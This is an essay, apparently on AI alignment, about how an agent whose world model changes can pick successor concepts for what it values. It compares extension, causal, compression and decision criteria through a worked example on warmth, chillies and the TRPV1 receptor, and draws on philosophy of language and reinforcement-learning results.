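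On the causal theory, the visitor and the local are talking about different properties, as Putnam's two English speakers were when they said "water" about H₂O and XYZ. They would therefore not be disagreeing, just as people who use one name for different liquids are not. Horgan and Timmons think it is clear that they disagree, and that "good" refers to the same property when either of them uses it. The decision criterion gives this result because the word has the same role in both places.

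Väyrynen replies that critics have left out part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the causes connecting the word to the property tend to bring people's beliefs about the property closer to the truth. If the two planets' views about what is good converge as they keep reasoning, Boyd can say that they were talking about the same thing all along and had competing theories of it. If their views never converge, even without bias or bad luck, the planets must differ in some further way. The word may have a different role on each planet, or one planet may have started with too many false beliefs or used methods unsuited to the subject. Väyrynen argues that in each of these cases it is no longer obvious that the planets mean the same thing by "good".

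This is a good defence of Boyd, but it assumes moral realism, on which at most one of two diverging planets can be on the way to the truth. Someone who thinks people on both planets could reason equally well and still reach different conclusions will not accept that there must be a hidden difference. Väyrynen also mentions Boyd's suggestion that if the two planets develop incompatible but comparably good ways for people to flourish, "good" might partially denote each, as Field thought Newton's "mass" partially denoted two quantities.

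Critics such as Janice Dowell distrust the method because we are competent in English, not in an invented language that resembles it. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, avoids some of this difficulty by removing the second planet. In his cases, one person recognises that her moral beliefs don't match the facts that supposedly give her moral words their content, but she keeps the beliefs anyway. This is closer to an ontology shift, in which a single agent learns something surprising about its own concept. The cases also suggest that people don't treat "good" as they treat "water", since someone who learned that the liquid in her glass was XYZ would, on Putnam's view, have to stop calling it water.

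### Whether the role settles what the word applies to

Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, doubts that two words with the same decision role must apply to the same things. He uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from that of ordinary descriptive words. On Lau's account of this role, people who think they ought to do something are typically motivated to do it, approve of others who do it, and blame themselves or others for failing to.

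Eklund gives two reasons to doubt that such a role fixes what "ought" refers to. First, prominent theories of reference also use other facts, such as causal links or common beliefs connecting "ought" to descriptive terms. Second, it is mysterious how the power to motivate people could pick out one property over another.

If he is right, another community could have an "ought" with the same role as ours that applies to different acts. We could know that we ought to keep a promise and also know that, in their sense of the word, we ought to break it. Asking which "ought" we ought to follow doesn't help, because the question already uses our "ought". They can ask the same question in their terms and get the opposite answer. Eklund, borrowing a phrase from Tristram McPherson, calls this an "alarming symmetry".

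The role might instead fix the reference. Hare thought that moral judgments have three features: they prescribe action, they apply equally to everyone in the same position, and they override other considerations. He tried to derive a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, from these features alone. Eklund answers that even if the derivation works, another community could guide its life by judgments with slightly different features. We would then face the same symmetry when choosing between roles as we did when choosing between things that fill one role.

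This limits what the decision criterion can do in an ontology shift. Suppose a nurse wants what is good for her patients, then learns from a better psychological theory that she had been treating their pleasure and the satisfaction of their wishes as one thing. Either could guide her choices as "good for them" used to. She can infer from the old concept's role in her decisions that she needs something to aim at, but a translation map has to specify which states contain more of it.

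Eklund suggests, without committing himself, that once she knows which act each candidate recommends, the remaining question of what to do is practical, and she answers it with a decision rather than a belief. That seems a fair description of an agent whose valued concept has split.

### Merging states without changing decisions

Computer scientists have an exact version of the criterion, which they developed to save work. A Markov decision process is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. A planner can work faster if it merges states and treats each group as one, but it has to decide what the states in a group must have in common. Li, Walsh and Littman classified the options in 2006. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the classification,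 which runs from the strictest requirement to the loosest:

- the same dynamics, meaning the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group;
- the same value for every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
- the same value for every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the same best action, with the same value;
- the same best action.

The following example shows how much the loosest requirement leaves out. Each morning a patient is in one of three states (cold, flu or well) and chooses to rest or work. The patient aims to lose as few days as possible, where a day is lost if the patient is ill or rests. A patient who recovers stays well.

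| State | Chance of being well tomorrow after rest | After work | Days lost if the patient rests today | If the patient works today | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 50% | 20% | 2 | 2.6 | Rest |
| Flu | 10% | 5% | 10 | 10.5 | Rest |
| Well | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | Work |

(The expected days lost assume that the patient acts optimally from tomorrow on.) A cold and the flu have the same best action, so by the loosest standard they are one state, "needs rest". But they have different dynamics. One lasts ten days on average and the other lasts two, which makes them different illnesses.

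Having the same action values is a stricter test, but states can pass it and still differ in their dynamics. For example, an envelope containing £50 and a fair coin toss for £100 have the same value to an agent that maximises expected money, although only the envelope's result is certain.

Walsh and colleagues report that a planner who uses any of the four stricter requirements will still find an optimal policy for the original model. Merging by best action alone can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the patient, once well, has to visit either a nephew with a cold or a niece with flu, and is equally likely to fall ill from either visit. A planner who has merged the two illnesses because they call for the same action can still choose correctly what to do when the patient is ill, but will see no difference between the visits and may choose the niece.

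Their demonstration uses a small grid in which the agent can also change a colour and a counter, each with $d$ settings. The penalty for changing the colour varies with the colour's setting, while the penalty for changing the counter is always the same. With $d = 10$, each square of the grid stands for 100 states. Merging by action values reduces these to ten, because the colour affects the penalty for an action the agent could take. Merging by best action and its value reduces them to one, because changing the colour is never worthwhile. Merging by best action alone also drops one of the grid's two coordinates, which the planner needs. So an agent's best choices may reveal nothing about its concept of colour, even if it can see colours.

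### From many goals to a world model

A second goal can separate the cold from the flu. Suppose the patient will fall ill many times and has to bet on how often a night's rest brings recovery. Over 50 nights with a cold, an agent that knows the odds will bet on more than 24 recoveries but not on more than 25. Over 50 nights with the flu, it will bet on more than four but not on more than five. These cutoffs show that it expects a night's rest to cure a cold about half the time and the flu about a tenth of the time.

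Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. By offering the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues, one can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition between states, with an error of at most

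$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, this method estimates a probability of 50 per cent to within ten percentage points. With 201 steps, the estimate is within five. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. At 51 steps, the estimate for an event with a probability of 1 per cent can be off by up to two percentage points, so the agent could perform this well while treating the event as impossible.

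The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from the behaviour of an optimal agent whose goals concern only the next state. In experiments, they trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

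So the decision criterion approaches the causal criterion as the number of goals grows, because two candidates that play the same part in enough long plans must have nearly the same dynamics. The two criteria still don't fully agree. If a patient's fever and headache always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether one causes the other, so we can't learn the answer from its choices among goals. The theorem also covers only environments the agent can fully observe, but many valued concepts are latent variables.

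The procedure is also less useful in an ontology shift for two other reasons. First, an agent that cares only about diamonds has few goals. We can ask what it would do if it wanted graphite, or wanted a diamond to burn, but the answers then reflect its beliefs about diamonds, not its own preferences. Second, the procedure defines goals using states the agent already recognises, so if the old and new models have no states in common, somebody has to translate the goals before comparing the decisions.

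### Which choices count

The criterion may seem circular. An agent with a new model wants to know which candidate to value so that it can decide what to do, but if the answer depends on its decisions, it has to make them first.

This criterion may also seem trivial. Suppose the diamond agent wants stamps after its ontology shift. It now compares plans by how many stamps they produce and gives up other things to get more, so "stamp" guides its choices just as "diamond" did. If that made the two concepts the same, no agent could lose its old goal, because any new goal would count as the old one. This is a version of Foot's complaint about the tree, because a role that anything can fill doesn't identify what fills it.

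Both objections assume that $K$ includes choices the agent makes after the shift. The natural reply is to restrict $K$ to choices between options that the agent could describe in its old model and ranked with confidence. The agent had completed those rankings before the shift, so it can consult them without deciding anything new. This rules out "stamp", because the old agent would have given up any number of stamps for a diamond.

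These choices can include ones the agent never faced, which gives the criterion more evidence than a record of past behaviour would. For example, the agent could use its old model to rank an asteroid of diamond above a planet of glass without having been offered either. But it couldn't use that model to rank a diamond of carbon-12 against one of carbon-14, so candidates that differ only in how they treat isotopes all pass.

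In one respect the criterion is even looser than agreement on familiar cases. Suppose an agent values diamonds and rubies equally, gram for gram. If its new model swapped the two throughout its goal, every preference would stay the same, so by this test "ruby" is as good a successor to "diamond" as "diamond" is. The criterion can therefore preserve what the agent values while matching the wrong concepts.

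An agent's old choices can also rest on mistakes. The machine that hunted witches endorsed killing the people whom their neighbours accused, so translating "witch" as "person whom the neighbours accuse" would reproduce all those choices. Whether that translation is wrong depends on why the machine made the choices. If it wanted witches killed only to reduce disease, a better model of disease removes the reason for the killings, and the machine needs no successor for "witch". If getting rid of witches was its final goal, its choices alone give no way to correct the error. An agent that uses this criterion therefore has to record which things it wanted as ends, as well as what it chose.

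### Inheriting value from what a thing consists of

Under Arbital's default, a thing's value passes to whatever the thing turns out to consist of. The default avoids some of these problems by starting with a discovery rather than a choice. Suppose a woman wants her friends to be happy and then learns that happiness consists of neurons firing in certain patterns. By default, she should care about those patterns as she cared about happiness, because they are what her friends' happiness was all along, not a substitute for it.

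Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the principle, concedes that coherence cannot require this. If she stopped caring about happiness altogether, she would not want to change back. But while she is still torn, she can ask what she would have valued if she had always known what happiness consists of and nobody had ever told her to find it upsetting. She would probably have wanted her friends to be happy and seen no problem.

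The principle uses the word "should", and some people think that "should" refers to a basic property that science will never find. If "should" needs the same treatment as happiness, the argument for the treatment seems circular. Arbital's answer is that we can start with a rough notion of "should", use it to reach a clearer one, and then check that what we did was right by the clearer notion. This shows that the position is consistent, but giving up on "should" entirely would also be consistent, so the check doesn't itself support the position.

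A value can also rest on a theory that turns out to be false. Someone who thinks goodness is whatever God commands, and then stops believing in God, could look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that. Arbital suggests she will probably prefer to go back to the feelings she had before she adopted the theory, and apply those to the world as she now understands it. By contrast, a believer in private property who learns that her possessions are made of atoms can keep her theory, because it didn't rest on a mistake about atoms.

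It's hard to say how far back to go. Yudkowsky notes that Christian beliefs about equal souls seem to have helped produce the antislavery movement. An atheist who discarded everything that grew out of those beliefs might discard the belief that all people have equal rights, which many would count among their best moral beliefs. He leaves open whether to keep explicit moral theories wherever possible, keep only those with strong arguments, or start again from feelings alone.

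The principle can't replace a criterion of sameness, because it applies only once the agent knows that X consists of Y. Yudkowsky also allows that the default isn't enough in more complicated cases, such as when a person had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing.

### Ten positions that become a hundred

A correct translation between two world models can still leave the agent's values in the new model undetermined. Colthurst (2013) imagines a robot that believes it lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along as possible. Position $x$ has a utility of $x$. The robot then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious translation map divides the new position by ten and rounds down. New positions 20 to 29 all translate to old position 2, so each gets a utility of 2.

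The result is a staircase, where the robot gains a whole unit by moving from 29 to 30 but nothing by moving from 20 to 29. Colthurst thinks the robot probably wants something smoother, such as $x/10$. The two utilities can lead to different actions. Suppose the robot is at position 20, has enough power for five steps, and loses 0.05 units of utility per step. On the staircase, it gains nothing from five steps, so it stays. With the smooth utility, it gains 0.5 and loses only 0.25, so it moves.

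De Blanc's map is probabilistic, so the utilities it produces can rise gradually, as a commenter points out. But the map is designed to match the two models' predictions, which doesn't guarantee that it gives the positions in between the values the robot wants.

Colthurst would require only that the new utilities average out to the old one over each group of ten. (The function $x/10$ averages 0.45 too much in every group, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without affecting any choice.) Many functions meet the requirement, including one that rises along the line and one that falls within each group and then jumps. To choose among them, the robot needs what Colthurst calls meta-preferences, which are preferences about which utility function to have. He suggests three considerations:

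- smoothness, so that states a few actions apart have similar values;
- symmetry, so that a difference that doesn't affect how the robot's actions work doesn't affect value either;
- simplicity, so that a short, fast program can calculate the utility.

None of these is reliable everywhere. Smoothness is a poor guide at the edge of a cliff, where one step separates safety from death. Colthurst also describes a robot that is cautious about one resource, preferring a certain amount to an even chance of twice as much. If it later discovers a second resource, its old goal doesn't determine whether it should be cautious about that one too. He says there is no predetermined right answer, and designers must give their robots good meta-preferences as well as good goals.

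The diamond agent has the same freedom. Suppose its old goal gave 1 unit of value for each carbon atom in a diamond. In natural stones, about one carbon atom in ninety is carbon-13. The agent could now give every carbon atom 1 unit, or it could give each carbon-12 atom 1.011 units and each carbon-13 atom nothing. Both rules give a natural stone almost exactly its old value, so both agree with the choices the agent would have made between such stones under its old model. But the second rule would give the agent a reason to replace the carbon-13 in every diamond it owned. Most people would prefer the first rule because it is simpler, but the agent's old choices between stones don't show a preference for simple rules.

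## A worked case in which the criteria disagree: warmth

Most examples so far have illustrated a single criterion. Comparing the criteria properly requires applying all four to the same evidence and the same two candidates. The example here is based on Arbital's remark about someone who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing. The agent and its numbers are fictional, but the biology is real.

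The agent values warm things, and its old model treats warmth as a single property. It has met 100 objects:

- 60 objects, such as stoves and kettles, are physically hot and feel hot;
- 35 objects, such as ice cubes and garden stones, are not hot and don't feel hot;
- 5 objects are chillies at room temperature, which only feel hot.

The old model called the stoves, kettles and chillies warm, which makes 65 warm objects.

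The new model has no such property, but it has two candidates. One is high kinetic energy, meaning that an object's particles are moving fast in a disordered way. The other is activation of the heat receptor, a protein in the nerves that respond to painful heat.

### The heat receptor

Chillies burn because they contain capsaicin. Caterina, Schumacher and colleagues (1997), in *The capsaicin receptor*, found the protein it acts on. They copied the genes active in rodents' sensory nerve cells, divided the copies into batches of about 16,000, and put each batch into human kidney cells, which don't normally react to capsaicin. When one batch made some cells react, they kept subdividing it until a single gene was left. The protein this gene codes for, now called TRPV1, is a channel that lets calcium and other charged particles into the cell.

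Extracts from four kinds of pepper opened the channel, and the peppers rated hotter had a stronger effect, with habanero the strongest. Heat also opened the channel. Frog eggs with the gene responded no more than ordinary eggs at temperatures up to 40 °C, but much more above that. Chillies and stoves therefore produce a burning feeling partly through the same protein, so the old model had some reason to group them together.

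Calling TRPV1 "the heat receptor" is a simplification. In *Human heat sensation*, Heber, Resch and colleagues (2024) injected increasingly hot fluid into the forearms of 48 volunteers, with and without drugs that block four suspected heat sensors. Only the drug that blocks TRPV1 reduced the pain. Even at the temperature where TRPV1 mattered most, it accounted for less than half of the pain, so people must have at least one heat sensor that nobody has identified.

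Mild warmth is more complicated still. Abd El Hay, Kamm and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging roles of TRPV1 and TRPM2 in warm-temperature detection*, found that fewer nerve cells responded to it in mice lacking TRPV1. But the mice that no longer preferred a chamber at 31 °C to one at 38 °C were those lacking a different channel, TRPM2. The example ignores these complications by assuming that one receptor produces every feeling of heat and that all 60 hot objects are hot enough to open it.

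### Four verdicts

The extension criterion compares each candidate with the old labels. The receptor matches all 100, because it responds to exactly the 65 objects labelled warm in the old model. Kinetic energy leaves out the chillies and matches only 95, so this criterion favours the receptor.

For the causal criterion, suppose the agent's old theory of warmth had four clauses:

1. Warm things melt ice quickly.
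2. Warmth passes from warmer things to cooler ones.
3. Metal expands when it gets warmer.
4. Things feel hot when they are warm, and only then.

Kinetic energy fits the first three criteria but fails the fourth, because chillies feel hot without it. The agent hadn't noticed this conflict between its theory and its labels because it had never put a chilli on ice. The receptor fits only the fourth criterion. A stove would melt ice just as fast if its owner took a drug that blocked the receptor. Kinetic energy is therefore the closer fit.

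In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) gives a reason to discount the fourth clause. He holds that heat is molecular motion, and that the sensation is only how people pick it out. Heat could exist with nobody to feel it, and someone eating a chilli can have the sensation without any heat. If the fourth clause is only about how people detect warmth, kinetic energy fits the other three. But Kripke treats pain differently, because having the feeling of pain is being in pain. If the agent valued warmth for the feeling, the fourth clause would matter more than the other three together, and even the receptor would only be a stand-in for that feeling.

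For compression, the data are two facts about each object: whether it melts an ice cube within a minute, and whether it feels hot. The agent has now tested all 100 objects, including the chillies. Three combinations occur, in proportions of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so recording both facts takes

$$-0.60\log_2 0.60 - 0.35\log_2 0.35 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 = 1.188$$

bits per object. Suppose the new model already describes the physical make-up of each object. Once the agent has stated a rule for calculating a candidate, it can then work out the candidate's value for every object at no extra cost.

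Kinetic energy identifies the 60 objects that melt ice and feel hot. Among the other 40, it doesn't show which 5 feel hot. The receptor identifies the 65 that feel hot, but not which 5 of those fail to melt ice. With $H(p)$ as before for the bits needed to record a yes-or-no fact of probability $p$, the amounts left over are

$$0.40 \times H(5/40) = 0.217 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.65 \times H(5/65) = 0.254.$$

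Together, the two candidates leave nothing unexplained. The new model already needs kinetic energy for the rest of its physics, so we only have to decide whether to add the receptor. Adding it saves 21.7 bits over the 100 objects, so it is worth including if its rule takes fewer than 21.7 bits to state. If it is added, the old concept splits in two, because it had covered two regularities.

The two-way compression test, which checks whether the old concept and a candidate make each other redundant, gives a different answer. The receptor passes because it matches the old label "warm" on all 100 objects. But the test takes the old labels as given, so this result only repeats the extension criterion. The bit count depends instead on what the objects do.

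The decision criterion requires a record of choices. Suppose the agent chose between a stove and a block of ice 20 times and always took the stove. It would have made the same choices whether it cared about kinetic energy or about the receptor, so the criterion can't distinguish the two.

| Criterion | Kinetic energy | Heat receptor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Matches 95 of 100 labels | Matches 100 of 100 | Receptor |
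| Causal role | Fits 3 of 4 clauses | Fits 1 of 4 | Kinetic energy |
| Compression | Leaves 21.7 bits | Leaves 25.4 bits | Both, if the receptor's rule takes under 21.7 bits; otherwise kinetic energy |
| Decision role | Fits 20 of 20 choices | Fits 20 of 20 | None |

### Changing one input at a time

Suppose 15 of the cold objects had been chillies, making 20 chillies in all. The receptor still matches every label, but kinetic energy now matches only 80. The result under the strict extension criterion stays the same. A version that allows errors on 5 per cent of cases would have accepted both candidates before, but now rejects kinetic energy. The causal result doesn't change, because chillies still don't melt ice quickly. In the compression test, adding the receptor now saves 40 bits instead of 21.7. If its rule takes 30 bits to state, the test now accepts both candidates instead of kinetic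 energy alone.

Suppose there are again five chillies, but 35 of the other objects are hot and 60 are cold. Kinetic energy then leaves 25.4 bits and the receptor leaves 21.7, exactly the reverse of before. If the agent could keep only one candidate, and the two rules were equally long, its choice would depend on whether it happened to own more hot things or more cold ones, which is a poor basis for deciding what "warm" meant.

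The example also has no lukewarm baths. Suppose we add six at 38 °C, which the agent calls warm and which count as having high kinetic energy. If the receptor worked in people as it did in the frog eggs, these baths would not open it. The receptor would then match 100 of the 106 labels and kinetic energy would match 101, so the extension criterion would favor kinetic energy instead. The evidence from mice suggests that real nerves don't respond as neatly as this, but the verdict still depends on which warm things the agent has met.

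The causal verdict depends on the clauses in the cook's theory. The theory might be that warm food melts butter, burns the tongue and makes people reach for a drink, and that nothing else does the last two. Counting the final clause as two gives five in all. Kinetic energy fits the first three, since hot soup does all three, but it fails the last two because chillies also burn the tongue and make people reach for a drink. The receptor fits every clause except the one about butter. It is therefore the better match, by four clauses to three, although the cook could have called exactly the same 65 objects warm.

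The decision criterion can reach a verdict from one suitable choice. Suppose the agent once paid a coin to swap an ice cube for a chilli. The swap makes sense if warmth is the receptor's activation, but wastes the coin if warmth is kinetic energy, since neither object was warm in that sense. The criterion, which previously gave no verdict, therefore now favours the receptor's activation. If the agent had refused to pay anything, it would have favoured kinetic energy. As with the machine that hunted witches, the agent's reason matters. If it bought the chilli to thaw a frozen lock, the purchase doesn't show that it valued the feeling.

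### A hot tile that people can hold

Real objects can also be hot without feeling hot. In Purdue University's chemistry demonstration *13.4 The Space Shuttle Tile Demo*, someone heats a small cube of the space shuttle's heat-shield material until it glows red, waits 10 to 30 seconds, and picks it up with bare fingers. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Thermal Covers Control Space Shuttle Skin Temperature* reports that people can hold a piece by its edges while the centre is still glowing.

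The material conducts heat so badly that little energy reaches the skin, and the heat receptor presumably stays shut. But by Purdue's figure for specific heat, a tile with an average temperature of 500 °C still holds enough energy to melt nearly its own weight in ice, though it would do so slowly.

If the agent had never met such a tile, its old labels would not include one. It has to extend whatever it has already chosen:

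- with the receptor, which the extension criterion favoured, the tile is not warm;
- with kinetic energy, which the causal criterion favoured, it is very warm;
- with both, it is warm in one respect and not in the other;
- with only the 20 choices between stoves and ice, the agent has no reason to rank the tile above or below an ice cube.

These answers lead to very different behaviour. An agent that wanted to fill its house with warm things could fill it with glowing tiles under one answer and with cold chillies under the other.

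The old model would probably have classified the tile as "not warm" if the agent had first touched it, and as "warm" if the agent had first seen it melting a hole in some ice. Wilson's islanders likewise call an aeroplane a bird or a house depending on where they first see it.

Similarly, if warmth is activation of the receptor, a kettle becomes less warm when its owner takes a drug that blocks the receptor. The review *TRPV1* lists accidental burns as one of the two main side effects of such drugs. An agent with a goal defined this way would also have to decide whose receptors count.

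"High kinetic energy" could mean a lot of energy per particle, which is roughly what temperature measures, or a lot of energy in total. The difference doesn't show up with stoves and kettles, but it does in the Sun's outer atmosphere. NASA's *Traveling to the Sun* explains that a spacecraft can fly through this gas, which is over a million degrees Fahrenheit, without taking in much heat from it, because the particles move very fast but there are very few of them. The clause about melting ice fits total energy, since a bottle of that gas would melt almost none, but the clause about warmth passing to cooler things fits energy per particle, since a spark gives heat to a bath that contains far more energy than it does. Using the causal criterion, the agent can choose kinetic energy over the receptor, but it still has to choose between these two kinds.

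### What more data would settle

With enough objects, the compression criterion would lead the agent to keep both concepts. On the original 100 objects, the saving is only 21.7 bits. Five random letters take more than that, and nobody could describe a nerve receptor so briefly, so the agent would probably keep only kinetic energy, unless its new model already included the receptor for some other reason. But the saving grows with the number of objects. With 1,000 objects in the same proportions it is 217 bits, and with enough objects it exceeds the length of any fixed rule.

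*Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (Norsen, 2010) describes a similar case in the history of science. The first thermometers date from the early 1600s, and their users thought they measured how warm things feel. Then the readings began to conflict with the senses. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo found that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, though it feels colder. In 1710 someone blew air at a thermometer with bellows and the reading didn't change, though moving air feels cooler. Norsen argues that the concept of temperature came out of such puzzles. On his account the senses had not been wrong, because how warm a thing feels also depends on its material, its texture and the warmth of the hand touching it. People kept both concepts, temperature and felt warmth, although their word "warm" had not distinguished them.

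The decision criterion's failure to settle the case is also easy to fix. One well-understood choice involving a chilli could be enough, whereas another thousand choices between stoves and ice would add nothing. A more detailed biological account would help too, since it could replace the single receptor with whatever combination of sensors produces the feeling of heat.

Further measurements of the chillies won't settle the disagreement between extension and causal role, because the answer depends on whether the old labels or the old theory should take priority. People who favour either criterion can agree that the chillies are at room temperature, that they open the receptor but don't melt ice quickly, and that the old model labelled them warm. They disagree about whether those five labels were mistakes.

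If the agent still has a copy of the old model, that copy might provide some evidence. The agent could input the fact that chillies don't melt ice and check whether the model still labels them warm. If it doesn't, 60 objects are labelled warm. Kinetic energy matches the corrected labels for all 100 objects and the receptor matches them for 95, so the two criteria now agree. If the model keeps the label and drops the rule that warm things melt ice, the causal case for kinetic energy is weaker. But the result might depend on whether the agent inputs the fact about ice before or after a reminder of how a chilli feels. In that case, the old model never had a settled classification of chillies for the agent to discover.

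## What to do when the criteria disagree

Even if an agent knows everything about its chillies and stoves, different criteria may lead it to different successors to "warm". It still has to fill the house, so it must either settle the disagreement or find a way to act without settling it.

### One criterion or a mixture

The simplest view is that one criterion determines whether a concept is the same, and the others only provide evidence. This works well for gold. In the 1940s a scientist could define gold by the lines in its spectrum, whereas chemists now define it by the number of protons in its nucleus. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, remark that intuitively the concept has been the same all along. This is easy to explain if "gold" always meant the stuff with a certain underlying nature, and the old labels were evidence of which stuff that was. Similarly,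 a curator who finds that a nugget in the gold cabinet is pyrite corrects its label without changing her concept of gold.

The same criterion would be useless for "house" or "heirloom", which have no underlying nature to find. A defender could use different criteria for different kinds of concept, but would then need a rule for choosing among them. The right choice seems to depend on what people want the concept for. As Shapiro and Roberts point out, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have more reason to group them with oranges. With warmth, as in the chilli example, measurements alone aren't enough to choose between the old labels and the old theory.

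Perhaps a candidate only has to do well enough on all four criteria together. This would explain why no single criterion has become the accepted one, and why a candidate can fail one of them and still count as the same concept. But combining the criteria requires a way to score each one and a weight for each score. Suppose only extension and causal role count, and extension has weight $w$. In the warmth example, kinetic energy scored 95 per cent on extension and 75 per cent on causal role, while the receptor scored 100 and 25. Kinetic energy then wins unless $w$ is more than 10/11. If extension is instead a strict pass/fail test, kinetic energy scores 0 on it, and the receptor wins if $w$ is more than 1/3.

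### Features that come apart

Familiar cases can't show how to weigh the criteria against each other, because in those cases the criteria agree. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. Before the twentieth century, for example, people could define death as the stopping of the heart because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always accompanied it. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and have the patient walking the next day, so a police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

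Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, calls this *model splintering*. A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Let $H$, $U$ and $B$ each be 1 or 0, according to whether a person's heart has stopped, whether the person will never respond again, and whether the brain is decaying. An agent that wants to prevent deaths could count them as

$$D = \alpha H + \beta U + \gamma B, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1.$$

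In every familiar case the three features are all 0 or all 1, so $D$ is 0 or 1 for any weights that sum to 1. During a transplant only $H$ is 1, so $D = \alpha$. The choice of $\alpha$, which makes no difference in familiar cases, therefore determines whether the transplant counts as one death, a third of a death or none. Weights of −1, 1 and 1 also fit every familiar case, but they would count each transplant as a life gained.

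According to Armstrong, a goal splinters when the new model allows several natural ways to restate it and these restatements give different answers in cases that can really occur. Extra detail does no harm if the added features still always occur together, because every restatement then gives the same answer.

He also warns that updating a concept in small steps can hide a choice between meanings. Suppose a hospital computer learns "death" while it can detect only heartbeats. It then encounters transplants, still detecting only heartbeats, so it naturally restates its goal in terms of stopped hearts. When it later gets brain scanners, there is no apparent ambiguity, because its current concept clearly means a stopped heart. If it had compared the original deaths directly with the full model, heart and brain would have been equally good candidates for defining death. An agent should therefore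 compare each new model with its original cases, not only with its latest restatement of them.

Franklin and colleagues call the remedy *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The aim is sensible, but it requires a way to measure how much meaning is preserved, and the four criteria are competing proposals for how to do that.

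### Quine's indeterminacy

W. V. O. Quine would have said that there is nothing here to measure. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that would not settle the question, because the linguist first has to translate "the same as", and she can always translate it as "part of the same rabbit as".

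According to Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, Quine argued that such schemes hardly affect which sentences come out true. He concluded that no fact makes one of them correct. As George puts it in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, if there is one correct way to assign meanings to another person's sentences, there are many equally correct ways. Quine was claiming more than a shortage of evidence. If two theories about the inside of a star fit all the evidence anyone will ever have, he would still have said that at most one is true, but he denied that there is any comparable fact for a translation to get right.

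This view explains why further measurements of the chillies don't help, and it would spare the agent a pointless search. But Quine's argument is strongest when the choice of translation makes no difference to what anyone does. Someone who wants two rabbits in a hutch will do the same things if we translate her wish as one about rabbit parts, because the translation of "two" changes to compensate. When a hospital has to translate "death" as either heart death or brain death, no other change compensates, so the choice can affect whether surgeons operate.

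Quine also applied the doctrine to our own words. If it gave an agent a reason to stop caring about diamonds after an ontology shift, it would have given the same reason before the shift. He allowed many translations, but each has to fit what speakers accept and reject, so "gavagai" doesn't mean "cloud".

The most serious difficulty is that the choice of a successor concept isn't arbitrary just because no facts about meaning settle it. Even if "death" never had a settled meaning for transplant patients, some ways of extending the term would have let thousands of people die waiting for a heart.

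### Open texture

If the facts don't determine what a concept means, the agent may be choosing what to value. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this view on Arbital. Once his diamond agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for its purposes, and no further fact about the atom will settle that.

He thinks people are in the same position with chimpanzees. People used to value whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have some of those parts, including empathy and the ability to plan, but have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Even if we knew all of this for certain, whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense that matters here, would be a question about how much to care about the chimpanzee. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities answers that question, perhaps without noticing, because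 a definition that requires recursive language, for example, excludes chimpanzees.

Friedrich Waismann gave a general reason to expect such cases. In 1945 he argued that most concepts of things in the world have *open texture*, which means that a case could arise that neither the facts nor past use of the word would settle. For example, if a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, nothing anyone has said about cats would determine whether it was still a cat. Open texture differs from vagueness because we can't remove it in advance. We know where a vague word like "tall" is unclear, so we can agree that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, but we can't list every unexpected case that might arise for "cat".

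"Mother" is a real example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from a dictionary by Simon Blackburn. Apart from cases involving adoption or stepmothers, the woman who produced the egg used to be the same woman who carried the child and raised it. Now these can be three different people. Speakers can decide how the word applies to the new cases, use it in several senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". New terms make the situation easier to describe, but a man who promised to look after his mother still has to decide which of these women his promise covers.

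Waismann's example of open texture was a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. People who think science discovers the real boundaries of natural kinds will object that physicists might simply find out whether it was gold. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. That may well be right about the metal, but it doesn't help with "mother", because people can know exactly who did what and still disagree about who the mother is.

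Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), describes how a choice can matter without having a correct answer. There may be no single right way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but we can still care that whoever extends them does it our way, even if we can't say what that is. He adds that people may differ in how they would extend them, so an agent that extends concepts on our behalf needs to know whose way to follow.

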